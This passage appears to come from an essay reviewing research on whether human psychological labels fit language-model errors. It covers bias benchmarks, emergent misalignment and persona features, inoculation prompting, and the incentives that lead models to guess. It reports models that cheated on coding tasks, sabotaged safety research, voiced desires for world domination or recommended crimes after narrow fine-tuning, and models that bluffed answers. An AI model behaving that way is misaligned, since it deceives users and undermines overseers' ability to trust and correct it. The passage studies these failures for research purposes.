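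Codex, by contrast, had no options to choose between, and the planted function did not redescribe the problem. Jones and Steinhardt connect the two cases by saying that the framing effect, at its core, shows people relying on irrelevant information. Described that generally, the framing effect resembles almost any kind of distraction. They also offer a more direct explanation. In real code, a function with a placeholder for a body may well follow another one like it, so a model that predicts likely text will tend to repeat the placeholder. Someone could have designed the same experiment from that explanation without knowing Tversky and Kahneman's work.

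I think this result supports using bias research as a source of ideas, but gives no support to calling the fault a framing effect. A hypothesis can come from anywhere if the test is sound, and this test had a control and a telltale sign. Jones and Steinhardt say that evolution or complex systems might also supply ideas. They are careful with the label too, and head each experiment "Inspiration". Someone who took "framing effect" literally might tell the model to consider the problem from both sides, when it would be more obvious to try removing the stray function.

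The file-deletion result is stronger evidence that psychology is useful. Attribute substitution implied which wrong programs Codex would write and that the shortcut would become more common as the task got harder, neither of which follows from saying that Codex is easily distracted.

They also ran a closer copy of the human experiments on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that writes ordinary text. The anchoring test used 14 questions from a 1995 study, such as the length of the Mississippi, and first told the model that the answer was greater or less than some number. With anchors 50% above or below the truth, GPT-3's estimate moved towards the anchor 42.9% of the time and away from it 10.7% of the time, and 32.1% of its answers were gibberish. In the framing test, when the odds matched the original study, GPT-3 reversed its preference much as people do. At higher probabilities it chose the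 gamble under both descriptions. "Framing effect" is a fair name for what the model did here, although this finding is less useful than the deletion errors.

Some labels have lost nearly all connection with their human meaning. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, test for "compassion fade", which in people means that compassion weakens as the number of people in need goes up. Their test, taken from an existing benchmark, asks a model to compare two pieces of text and checks whether its verdict changes when it is shown the real names of the models that wrote them. The result is useful to anyone using a model as a judge, but the test has nothing to do with compassion, and a reader could not tell from the label what it measures.

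### A definition without a mind

The modest defence needs a definition of bias that does not presuppose a mind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give one in a footnote to *Deflating Deflationism*, a paper on whether language models have mental states. They anticipate the objection that calling a model's error a cognitive bias assumes that the model has cognition, and reply that they would happily define the term as "unexpected but systematic deviations from optimal task-performance".

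The concept of bias helps answer a common argument against machine reasoning. A sceptic finds a simple problem that a model gets wrong and concludes that the model was never reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that nobody treats people this way. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone, which is impossible. Psychologists conclude that people use a misleading shortcut in such cases, but still consider them capable of reasoning about probability. A model's failure might also be limited to certain kinds of problem. The word "bias" is useful because it prompts researchers to ask how far an error extends before drawing conclusions from it.

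However, the definition is very broad. It covers Codex's copying and almost any other error that a model makes reliably, such as miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Grzankowski and colleagues put letter-counting in a separate class, closer to a limit on perception. That is sensible, but it sorts errors by cause, which the behavioural definition was supposed to avoid. "Optimal" also depends on the task, since a repeated placeholder may be a good prediction but useless as a program.

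The definition makes "bias" safe to use by removing most of the word's meaning. A finding that a model "has a bias" then means little more than that a particular test produced a particular shift, and the finding's usefulness depends on the test.

### Surveys of many biases

Since 2022 researchers have run such tests on a much larger scale. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, which they chose mainly by how often management research mentions them. Each test is a pair of nearly identical decisions for an imaginary manager. In the anchoring test, one version asks what percentage of a budget to allocate. The other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87%. In its usual form, the score for a pair is

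m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two answers, normally without and with the trigger, and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction.

Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models. Most scores were positive when averaged over the models, with framing at 0.41 and anchoring at 0.39. Two were strongly negative because the models preferred change where people tend to stick with what they have.

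The finding that every bias appears in at least one model is weaker than it sounds, because with 600 pairings of a model and a bias, some human-like shifts would be likely even if models had little in common with people. The survey contains 1,000 tests for each bias, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a large average shift. But all 1,000 are variations on one basic design, and any quirk in that design would be present in every test. Because the survey starts from a list of human biases, it also can't find errors outside that list.

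Another difficulty is that Malberg and colleagues compared the models' overall biasedness with a score that measures inconsistency as well as bias. The score averages the size of the shifts and ignores their direction, so random shifts raise it instead of cancelling out. Their dummy model, which picked options at random, scored 0.54, higher than any real model. When direction was counted, its shifts averaged about zero, as they should.

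In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and collected over 2.8 million answers. They worked with psychologists on 220 scenarios and classed each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated. The average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for a very small Qwen model. This score does not compare answers with and without a bias trigger. A model that guessed between two options would give the biased one half the time, so the high figures for the smallest models may partly reflect guessing.

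Their standard of rationality is also debatable in places. In one example, a player can take 100 coins or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so they count taking the sure 100 as bias, though many economists would call it ordinary caution.

Knipper and colleagues' most useful result is that a model's bias score depends heavily on how the questions are phrased. They wrote each prompt at five levels of detail. The higher levels added more background and requests to be objective and accurate. More detail cut biased answers on the availability questions from 28% to 13%. On questions about overattribution, the tendency to explain behaviour by character rather than circumstances, the first step up in detail raised biased answers from 33% to 42%. They suspect that the extra detail drew attention to the misleading part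 of the scenario.

The phrasing and layout of a task can even change which model looks better, and researchers who use only one version cannot detect this. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six models five classic psychology tasks, each in 30 versions that differed only in phrasing and layout. When one version put either Qwen2-7B or Llama-3.1-8B at least ten points ahead of the other, the probability that another version reversed the result by at least as much was 0.16.

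The newest of these studies seems to contradict the earlier surveys. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven newer models from four developers 30 of Malberg and colleagues' items, five for each of six biases. Only anchoring went in the human direction. Framing was reliably reversed, with an average of −0.336, and three other biases leaned opposite to the human direction in all seven models. Kraishan concludes that the catalogue of human biases is the wrong checklist for auditing these systems, because an auditor who checks whether framing sways a model as it sways people will miss a model swayed just as far in the opposite direction.

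That would be an important result, but there may be a dull explanation for the minus signs. Kraishan's score is

s = k × (average answer with the trigger − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options. This subtracts in the opposite order from Malberg and colleagues' usual formula. With the same value of k, a human-like shift would come out negative on any item that the usual formula covers. Kraishan does state that positive scores mean the human direction, and may have allowed for the difference. Someone should still check the raw answers before relying on the reversal. Kraishan's own candidates for the disagreement are the newer models, the small number of items and the use of averages over ten answers.

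Results about the size of the shifts don't depend on the sign, and one of them directly tests a theory of human thinking. If a model's written reasoning works like slow, deliberate thought, more of it should reduce bias. Kraishan compared reasoning models with versions that answer at once and found the reasoning models no less biased. No model's bias reliably shrank as it reasoned for longer, although the range of reasoning lengths was narrow (Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620 tokens of reasoning per answer). Asking the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring slightly on all five items, but five items are too few to be sure. Kraishan makes the modest defence that the comparison with human deliberation is useful for generating hypotheses even though its main prediction failed.

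Remedies for human bias also have a mixed record on language models. Sumita and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two methods from crowdsourcing, where they reduce bias among paid annotators. Warning a model about a named bias generally helped, but telling it to answer as most people would had little effect overall and made one bias much worse. With the latter instruction, GPT-3.5 followed a stated majority opinion in 96% of cases, up from 52%.

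In practice, researchers don't always keep to the modest defence. The benchmark *CogBias* (2026) has good controls, since every question appears with and without a trigger and has a correct answer that a program can compute. But it groups biases into families "by their underlying mechanism", which a behavioural test can't justify. Three of its four families come from human psychology, and the fourth covers biases that arise from how developers train models. Evidence from inside the models could justify such a grouping, and researchers have begun to look for it in the case of anchoring.

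### False memories

Grzankowski and colleagues suggest two parallels between human biases and model errors. The first involves the Deese-Roediger-McDermott task, a standard test of false memory. People study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream", in which every word relates to a missing word, "sleep". Later, many confidently remember seeing "sleep". The usual explanation is that each word on the list partly activates the missing word in memory. Grzankowski and colleagues see a "tantalising parallel" with hallucinations in which a model states something false that fits the subject well, but they describe both parallels as only suggestive.

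Two groups have given the task to language models. De Langis and colleagues used lists on which people wrongly accept the missing word, or lure, 70% of the time. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, used similar lists. The table gives the share of words that each model wrongly said it had seen.

| Model | Lures | Other unseen words | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
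| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% | de Langis and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% | de Langis and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% | de Langis and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% | de Langis and colleagues |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% | de Langis and colleagues |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% | de Langis and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% | Cao and colleagues |

The larger open models rarely make the error. Qwen2 7B makes many mistakes, but no more on lures than on unrelated words, so relatedness doesn't cause them. Cao and colleagues count GPT-4.1's 11.4% as a parallel with people, but the parallel is weak, and the two small open models they also tested rejected every lure.

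This is roughly what one would expect, because the list is still in the prompt when the question arrives and the model can consult the exact words, as a person could with the list in hand. Systems that keep only a summary behave differently. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) describes a test on a retrieval model, which represents each word as 1,024 numbers so that words with similar meanings lie close together. The researchers counted a word as remembered if it lay close enough to the studied words, and set the cutoff so that no unrelated word passed. The system then accepted 58.3% of lures, compared with about 55% for people.

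*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reports the contrast within single models. A hybrid model carries information forward both by storing an entry for each earlier token and by keeping a running summary. When the researchers restricted two such models to the stored entries, both correctly classified "sleep" as absent. When they restricted the models to the summary, false acceptances rose sharply, while unrelated words caused few errors.

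The psychologists' task therefore proved useful for testing whether a system relies on exact words or on their general meaning, which is close to its original purpose in people. But it doesn't confirm the parallel with hallucination, because none of these experiments tested recall from a model's weights. When a model invents a birthday, it has no list in front of it and draws only on what it retained from training.

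### The Moses illusion

The second parallel is the question about Moses and the ark, which gave Kim and colleagues their term "semantic illusion". Grzankowski and colleagues report that early or small models often answered "two", as people do. They extend the comparison to an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash, his injured son goes to hospital, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models often gave the same answer to versions in which the mother had died or the wording stressed that the surgeon was a man. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases a familiar question triggers its learned answer too quickly.

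The resemblance is weaker for the riddle. Someone who answers "two" has missed a small slip and given the right answer to the question the speaker probably meant. The altered riddle states facts that rule out the usual answer, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that people may be less prone to that error. Still, the comparison suggests an easy and useful test, which is to change the detail that determines the answer to a famous question and see whether the model's answer changes too.

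Linguists can derive similar tests from their own theories. The Moses question contains a false presupposition, something that a sentence takes for granted without asserting it. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) applies linguistic theory to this kind of failure. Its experiments vary the words that introduce the assumption, the kind of sentence around them, and how probable the scenario is. The name "Moses illusion" doesn't suggest any of these variables, but researchers can change each one when a model accepts a false assumption.

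## The case that models err like people because they imitate people

A stronger defence of human terms than the modest one is that they sometimes identify the real cause of a model's errors, because a program that predicts human writing has to learn what people are like. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this argument in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*, written for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They say the basic idea isn't new, and their sources include Shanahan's description of a model as playing a role, which Ibrahim and Cheng recommend.

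### The author and the character

They start from the fact that much of the text a base model learns to predict is about people. In one of their example stories, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to track what each of them wants and knows. From many such texts, it learns to simulate a wide range of personas, including real people, fictional characters and robots from science fiction. Post-training then selects and refines one of these personas, the Assistant.

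Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They call it potentially "fraught" to attribute beliefs or goals to the network, but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as readers do with Hamlet. They claim only that the network predicts what a character with certain motives would do next, which makes the character's psychology a good guide to the output. Their claim is therefore compatible with the objection that a network has no motives.

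This leads to a prediction about training. Suppose developers train a model to give answer y to prompt x. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would say y in reply to x, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. In its strictest form this is Bayesian updating over possible characters c:

p(c | x, y) ∝ p(y | x, c) × p(c)

The answer shifts weight toward the characters who would probably have given it. Marks and colleagues think the strict form of this view is somewhat too strong, because post-training also seems to teach models some new things.

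### Emergent misalignment

Their most striking evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The educational version used nearly the same code, so the apparent intention behind it seems to have made the difference.

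In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, car maintenance and maths, also produced it. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned, which counts against the explanation that fine-tuning only wears away safety training.

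They then looked for the cause inside the model. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into features, directions that each track some recognisable property. From 2.1 million features, Wang and colleagues took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction v to the model's activity h:

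h′ = h + λv

If a feature helps cause the misbehaviour, a positive λ should make ordinary GPT-4o misbehave and a negative λ should make a misaligned version behave better. The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so it was named "toxic persona". Several of the next strongest features respond to sarcasm.

The name "toxic persona" does better on McDermott's test than most borrowed terms. Wang and colleagues also call the feature #10, and the steering results are the same under either name, but "toxic persona" also describes the texts that activate it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and a search of a million web documents for the features'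 origins found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf had one mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, read identical answers after a description of the speaker as reckless and again after a description of the same speaker as cautious, then recorded the directions in which its internal activity differed. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it did more than stop the misbehaviour from spreading. When Nadaf fine-tuned the same model on code, the educational version led to at least as much misalignment (4.5% to 8.0%) as the insecure version (1.8% to 5.2%). This counts against the persona explanation, which relies heavily on the educational version causing less misalignment.

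### How much of a person is it?

Two groups have since tested whether the misaligned models have anything like a single character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the bad behaviour is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal activity:

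d = 1 − cos(h_prompt, h_average)

After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data drew the most malicious answers. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the malice of the answers averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. For four models that were simply told to be evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08, although it ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. The paper concludes that fine-tuning doesn't give a model a general evil persona.

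The −0.73 probably overstates slightly how well the method works, since they averaged prompts in groups and reported each model's best-performing layer. A bigger problem is that distance predicts where the malice will appear but doesn't explain why a model trained on faulty code becomes malicious instead of merely careless. Marks and colleagues can also reply that they expect a shift in the odds between characters, which might vary with the topic.

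Li and colleagues also found that presenting the same content as code instead of advice or chat roughly halved the misalignment it caused. This result is harder to answer. Someone who gives harmful medical advice has the same character whatever the format, so a person reasoning only about character wouldn't expect the format to matter.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice picked the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always picked the aligned one. Yet in ten attempts at each question, these three gave at least one harmful answer to 65%,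 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

The theory fits both results if one adds that a malicious character would naturally lie about itself, just as Dijkstra's mock physicists could explain any falling stone by its desires and its laziness. Weckauff and colleagues have a more testable suggestion, that fine-tuning changes harmful behaviour and self-description separately. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the internal directions for the two were nearly at right angles. If that holds up, "persona" here means a loose bundle of traits, and knowing one may not help much in predicting the others.

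A third possibility is that the training damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes experiments to distinguish this from a simple shift towards bad characters.

### The bully in the school play

The persona account also suggests a fix, called inoculation prompting. Developers can keep the bad answers in the training data, add a request for them to the prompts, and leave the request out when people use the model. A model that writes insecure code unprompted looks malicious, but one that writes it on request is only following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to be a bully. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, describes a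 case in which Claude learned to cheat on coding tasks and then also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. That desire went away when the training prompts asked for the cheating.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example. When tested without that sentence, the models gave a much smaller share of misaligned answers than after ordinary fine-tuning on all three datasets, though they still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not the errors in it had no protective effect, so the meaning of the added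 words evidently matters.

However, inoculation also works on traits that have little to do with character. Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambience had a high score. The model learned this false pattern, but relied on it much less if the training prompts had included an instruction to score such reviews higher.

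Tan and colleagues suggest a statistical explanation that covers all these cases. Training adjusts a model according to how improbable it found the answer, and the usual measure of error is −log p(y | x). If a model gives a bad answer a probability of 1%, the error is about 4.6. If an added sentence raises the probability to 90%, the error is about 0.1, and there is little left to learn. On this view, the prompts that best elicit a behaviour beforehand should also inoculate best. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between the two of 0.57 to 0.90, and the highest was for the restaurant reviews. (In one of their coding experiments, though, the prompts elicited no cheating at all beforehand and inoculation still worked.)

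The two explanations are compatible, because asking a model to play a villain is one way to make villainous text less surprising. The appendix of *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that plain inoculation prompts often failed to bring out bad behaviour, and that the best of ten rewordings asked the model to play a villainous advisor.

But they don't always predict the same thing. Suppose the training prompts forbid cheating and the training answers cheat anyway. That suggests a worse character, so the persona account predicts more misalignment. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a research note on the Alignment Forum, reports that Anthropic had found this in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, but that fine-tuning on written examples did not reproduce it. A prompt saying that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat like this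 even seemed to reduce misalignment slightly, perhaps because it was implausible. The note also reports that simple inoculation prompts failed on more realistic cheating. The only inoculation prompt that worked there was built from the long prompt used to generate the training data.

The school play analogy may also give the wrong explanation for a fix that works. In an online discussion, *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, someone who worked on the project says the team's original theory was about making the instructions agree with the behaviour, which is roughly what the play does for the child. They now think the prompts work by making the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona. The wording can also matter in ways the analogy doesn't suggest. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution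 is correct" reduced flattery of the user much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

The timing also limits how much credit the analogy deserves. Betley and colleagues had already found that an educational framing prevented the effect, and both inoculation papers appeared months before Marks and colleagues published the comparison with the play. Adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text is a better example of a repair that the persona account suggests. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of good AI behaviour in pre-training made the finished assistant behave better, and more descriptions of bad behaviour made it behave worse.

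### Errors of character and errors of fact

Most of this evidence concerns malice. The obvious place to look for a link with false statements is a persona vector, a direction in a model's activity that corresponds to a character trait. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it is a difference between two averages:

v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

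Runjin Chen and colleagues built such vectors in 2025 for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to hallucinate. To build a vector, researchers give a model opposing instructions, have a second model judge which answers show the trait, and subtract the average activations for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows the same method. Marks and colleagues report that adding a vector brings out the behaviour, and that training data can also shift a model in the vector's direction.

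This makes hallucination look like a character trait, but the vector comes from a model that researchers told to hallucinate. The version of the prompts reproduced in *Steering at the Source* (2026) begins "You are a Hallucination assistant." The vector therefore captures a tendency to make things up on request, which may or may not have produced the three wrong birthdays in Kalai's example. Even if it did, subtracting the vector can't supply the right date, so at best the model would say that it doesn't know.

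In other experiments, changing a model's character did not always change its accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal advice but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors for the roles of sceptic and judge made models less sycophantic without adding factual errors, but the test covered only 16 facts.

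Sometimes, though, a persona explains a false statement. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. They think the training had made the Assistant more like someone from the 19th century. If so, teaching the model the current number would be a poor fix, because it has presumably learned that number already.

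The account explains errors in arithmetic and counting much less well. Marks and colleagues attribute errors like the miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK to the network's limits rather than to the character. None of these experiments tests whether a model shows anchoring because the people it imitates do.

### The authors' own doubts

Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator, and all of an AI assistant's goals belong to the Assistant character it simulates. At the other, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask.

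One of their examples falls in between. A network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows of nothing after 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the system misleads its users although neither character is lying, and a developer who looked inside it for signs of dishonesty might find none. The critics' complaint about the word "deception" therefore applies even if the persona account is largely right.

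They also worry that their evidence is selective. Researchers may find it easier to recognise features that a model learned from human text than features it acquired in post-training. If so, case studies of a model's internals will make it look more human than it is. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), for example, reports that base models encode emotions as well as post-trained models do, and counts this as support for the persona account, but a study that looks for emotions won't find whatever else post-training added. The same worry applies to the toxic persona feature. Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on pre-training text because they expected the important features to form in pre-training, so it was poorly suited to finding any that formed later.

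Developers are also doing more post-training, which could make assistants less like the characters in human text. Marks and colleagues say the account did not seem to predict behaviour any worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuition and give no measurements.

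## What causes hallucination, and what the word suggests

DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays raise two questions. Why didn't the model have the right date, and why did it give a date anyway, when the prompt told it to answer only if it knew? Missing knowledge answers only the first question, since a model without the date could have declined to answer. People who call the whole event a hallucination treat the two questions as one, but most of the research on causes addresses one or the other.

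### Why a base model makes errors

Kalai and colleagues explain the missing date with a theorem about base models. To rule out false training text as the cause, they assume that every training text is true, and they show that the model still makes errors. They argue that writing a valid text is harder than telling valid texts from false ones, because a model that writes has in effect classified every text it could have written as valid or false.

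The theorem needs a few symbols:

- V is the set of valid texts, and E is the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- p(x) is the probability of a text x in the distribution that supplies the training data, where every text in E has probability zero. p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to x.
- err is the probability that a text written by the model belongs to E.
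- err_iiv is the error rate on a sorting test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half the texts in the test come from p, and half are random picks from E. The model's verdict is "valid" if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, and "invalid" otherwise.
- δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above this cutoff and the total that p gives to the same texts.

The result is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

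This follows from the two ways the model can fail the sorting test. The first is to accept a false text, which the model does only if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|. Each false text comes up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model writes any false text it accepts at least twice as often as that text comes up in the test.

The model may also reject valid texts. If the texts at or below the cutoff have a total probability of b under p, they make up b/2 of the test, so they add b to 2·err_iiv. The model gives these texts a total probability of at least b − δ. Very little of that, at most |V|/|E|, can go to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and none gets more than 1/|E|. At least b − δ − |V|/|E| must therefore go to false texts. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

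A single unknown birthday shows how tight the bound can be. One date is valid and 364 are false. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so it rejects every date in the sorting test, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The bound on the error rate is therefore at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

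A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never be wrong. The theorem allows this, because δ would then be large: the model would put all its probability on a sentence that makes up only part of the training text. But pre-training works against such a model. It minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, and whenever δ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down would reduce that average. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model makes errors because it fits its training text well. (They call a small δ a weak form of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities of texts and not the confidence that an assistant expresses.)

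### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues get their figure for birthdays from a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. Suppose that ten training texts mention a birthday, eight of them Einstein's and one each for two people with obituaries in a local paper. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so about 20% of further mentions should concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen and can only guess.

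For facts with no pattern behind them, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them that are one-offs, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With a billion examples and a one-off share of 20%, the second and third terms each come to about half a percentage point, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 19% if δ is negligible. Kalai and colleagues round this to "at least 20%". With only a million examples the third term grows to about 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%.

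The proof holds even if a model memorises every fact it has seen, including those it saw only once. Its errors are then about people who never appeared in the training text. Facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how many others are missing from the text. The theorem assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. If users ask more often about obscure people, the error rate should be higher.

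The miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK have a different cause in the same framework: err_iiv is high because the model is badly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an old kind of program that chooses each word based only on the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it can't use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because "She" is too far back. On an even mix of such sentences about men and women, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. DeepSeek-V3 receives DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before answering, spells out the word and counts correctly.

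Kalai and colleagues list further causes, including false statements in real training text, questions unlike anything in the training data, and problems that no computer could solve in a reasonable time. None of the causes involves faulty perception of the world, although representing text as tokens comes close to limiting what the model can perceive.

### Why the assistant guesses

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues think it often doesn't, because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their work that Nature published in April 2026, develops this argument. The researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek "Perfect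 Guard Group Buy". The intended answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain, and no chatbot said that it didn't know or asked for context.

A made-up example shows the incentive to guess. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know 60 of the answers, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right. The model that guesses gets 64 right and 36 wrong on average, while the model that abstains gets 60 right and none wrong. The guesser scores higher if the test counts only right answers, but if the test also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the guesser's score falls to 28, below the other model's 60.

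Something similar happens on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. It still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

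Their remedy is to print the scoring rule in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. A threshold of 50% thus corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points and 90% to 9 points. (The 2025 paper gives the middle penalty as 2, which is a slip.) If the rule is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one are each right for some users, and nobody can say which behaved better.

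The Nature version includes an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer the SimpleQA questions twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer trying to raise a leaderboard score would have rejected it. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, the method beat the plain model at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero, though at zero the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

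This shows that a scoring rule can determine which method looks better. Kalai and colleagues didn't train any models under the new rule, so the result doesn't show that such training would reduce invented facts. With the rule stated in the prompt, the models abstained more as the penalty rose. But without the extra check, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than a program that always writes "I don't know" would have done.

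The proposal gives modest support to human comparisons. Kalai and colleagues reject the comparison with perception but keep the one with bluffing students in both versions. Their remedy also comes from exams. Several Indian entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. The comparison is useful because the student and the model face the same scoring incentives. A student who bluffs also knows they are bluffing, but the argument about scoring doesn't require a model to know this.

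### When a name is familiar

Scoring explains why developers might end up with models that guess. To learn what happens inside a model when it answers or declines, researchers have to look at its internal activity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with Google's small Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

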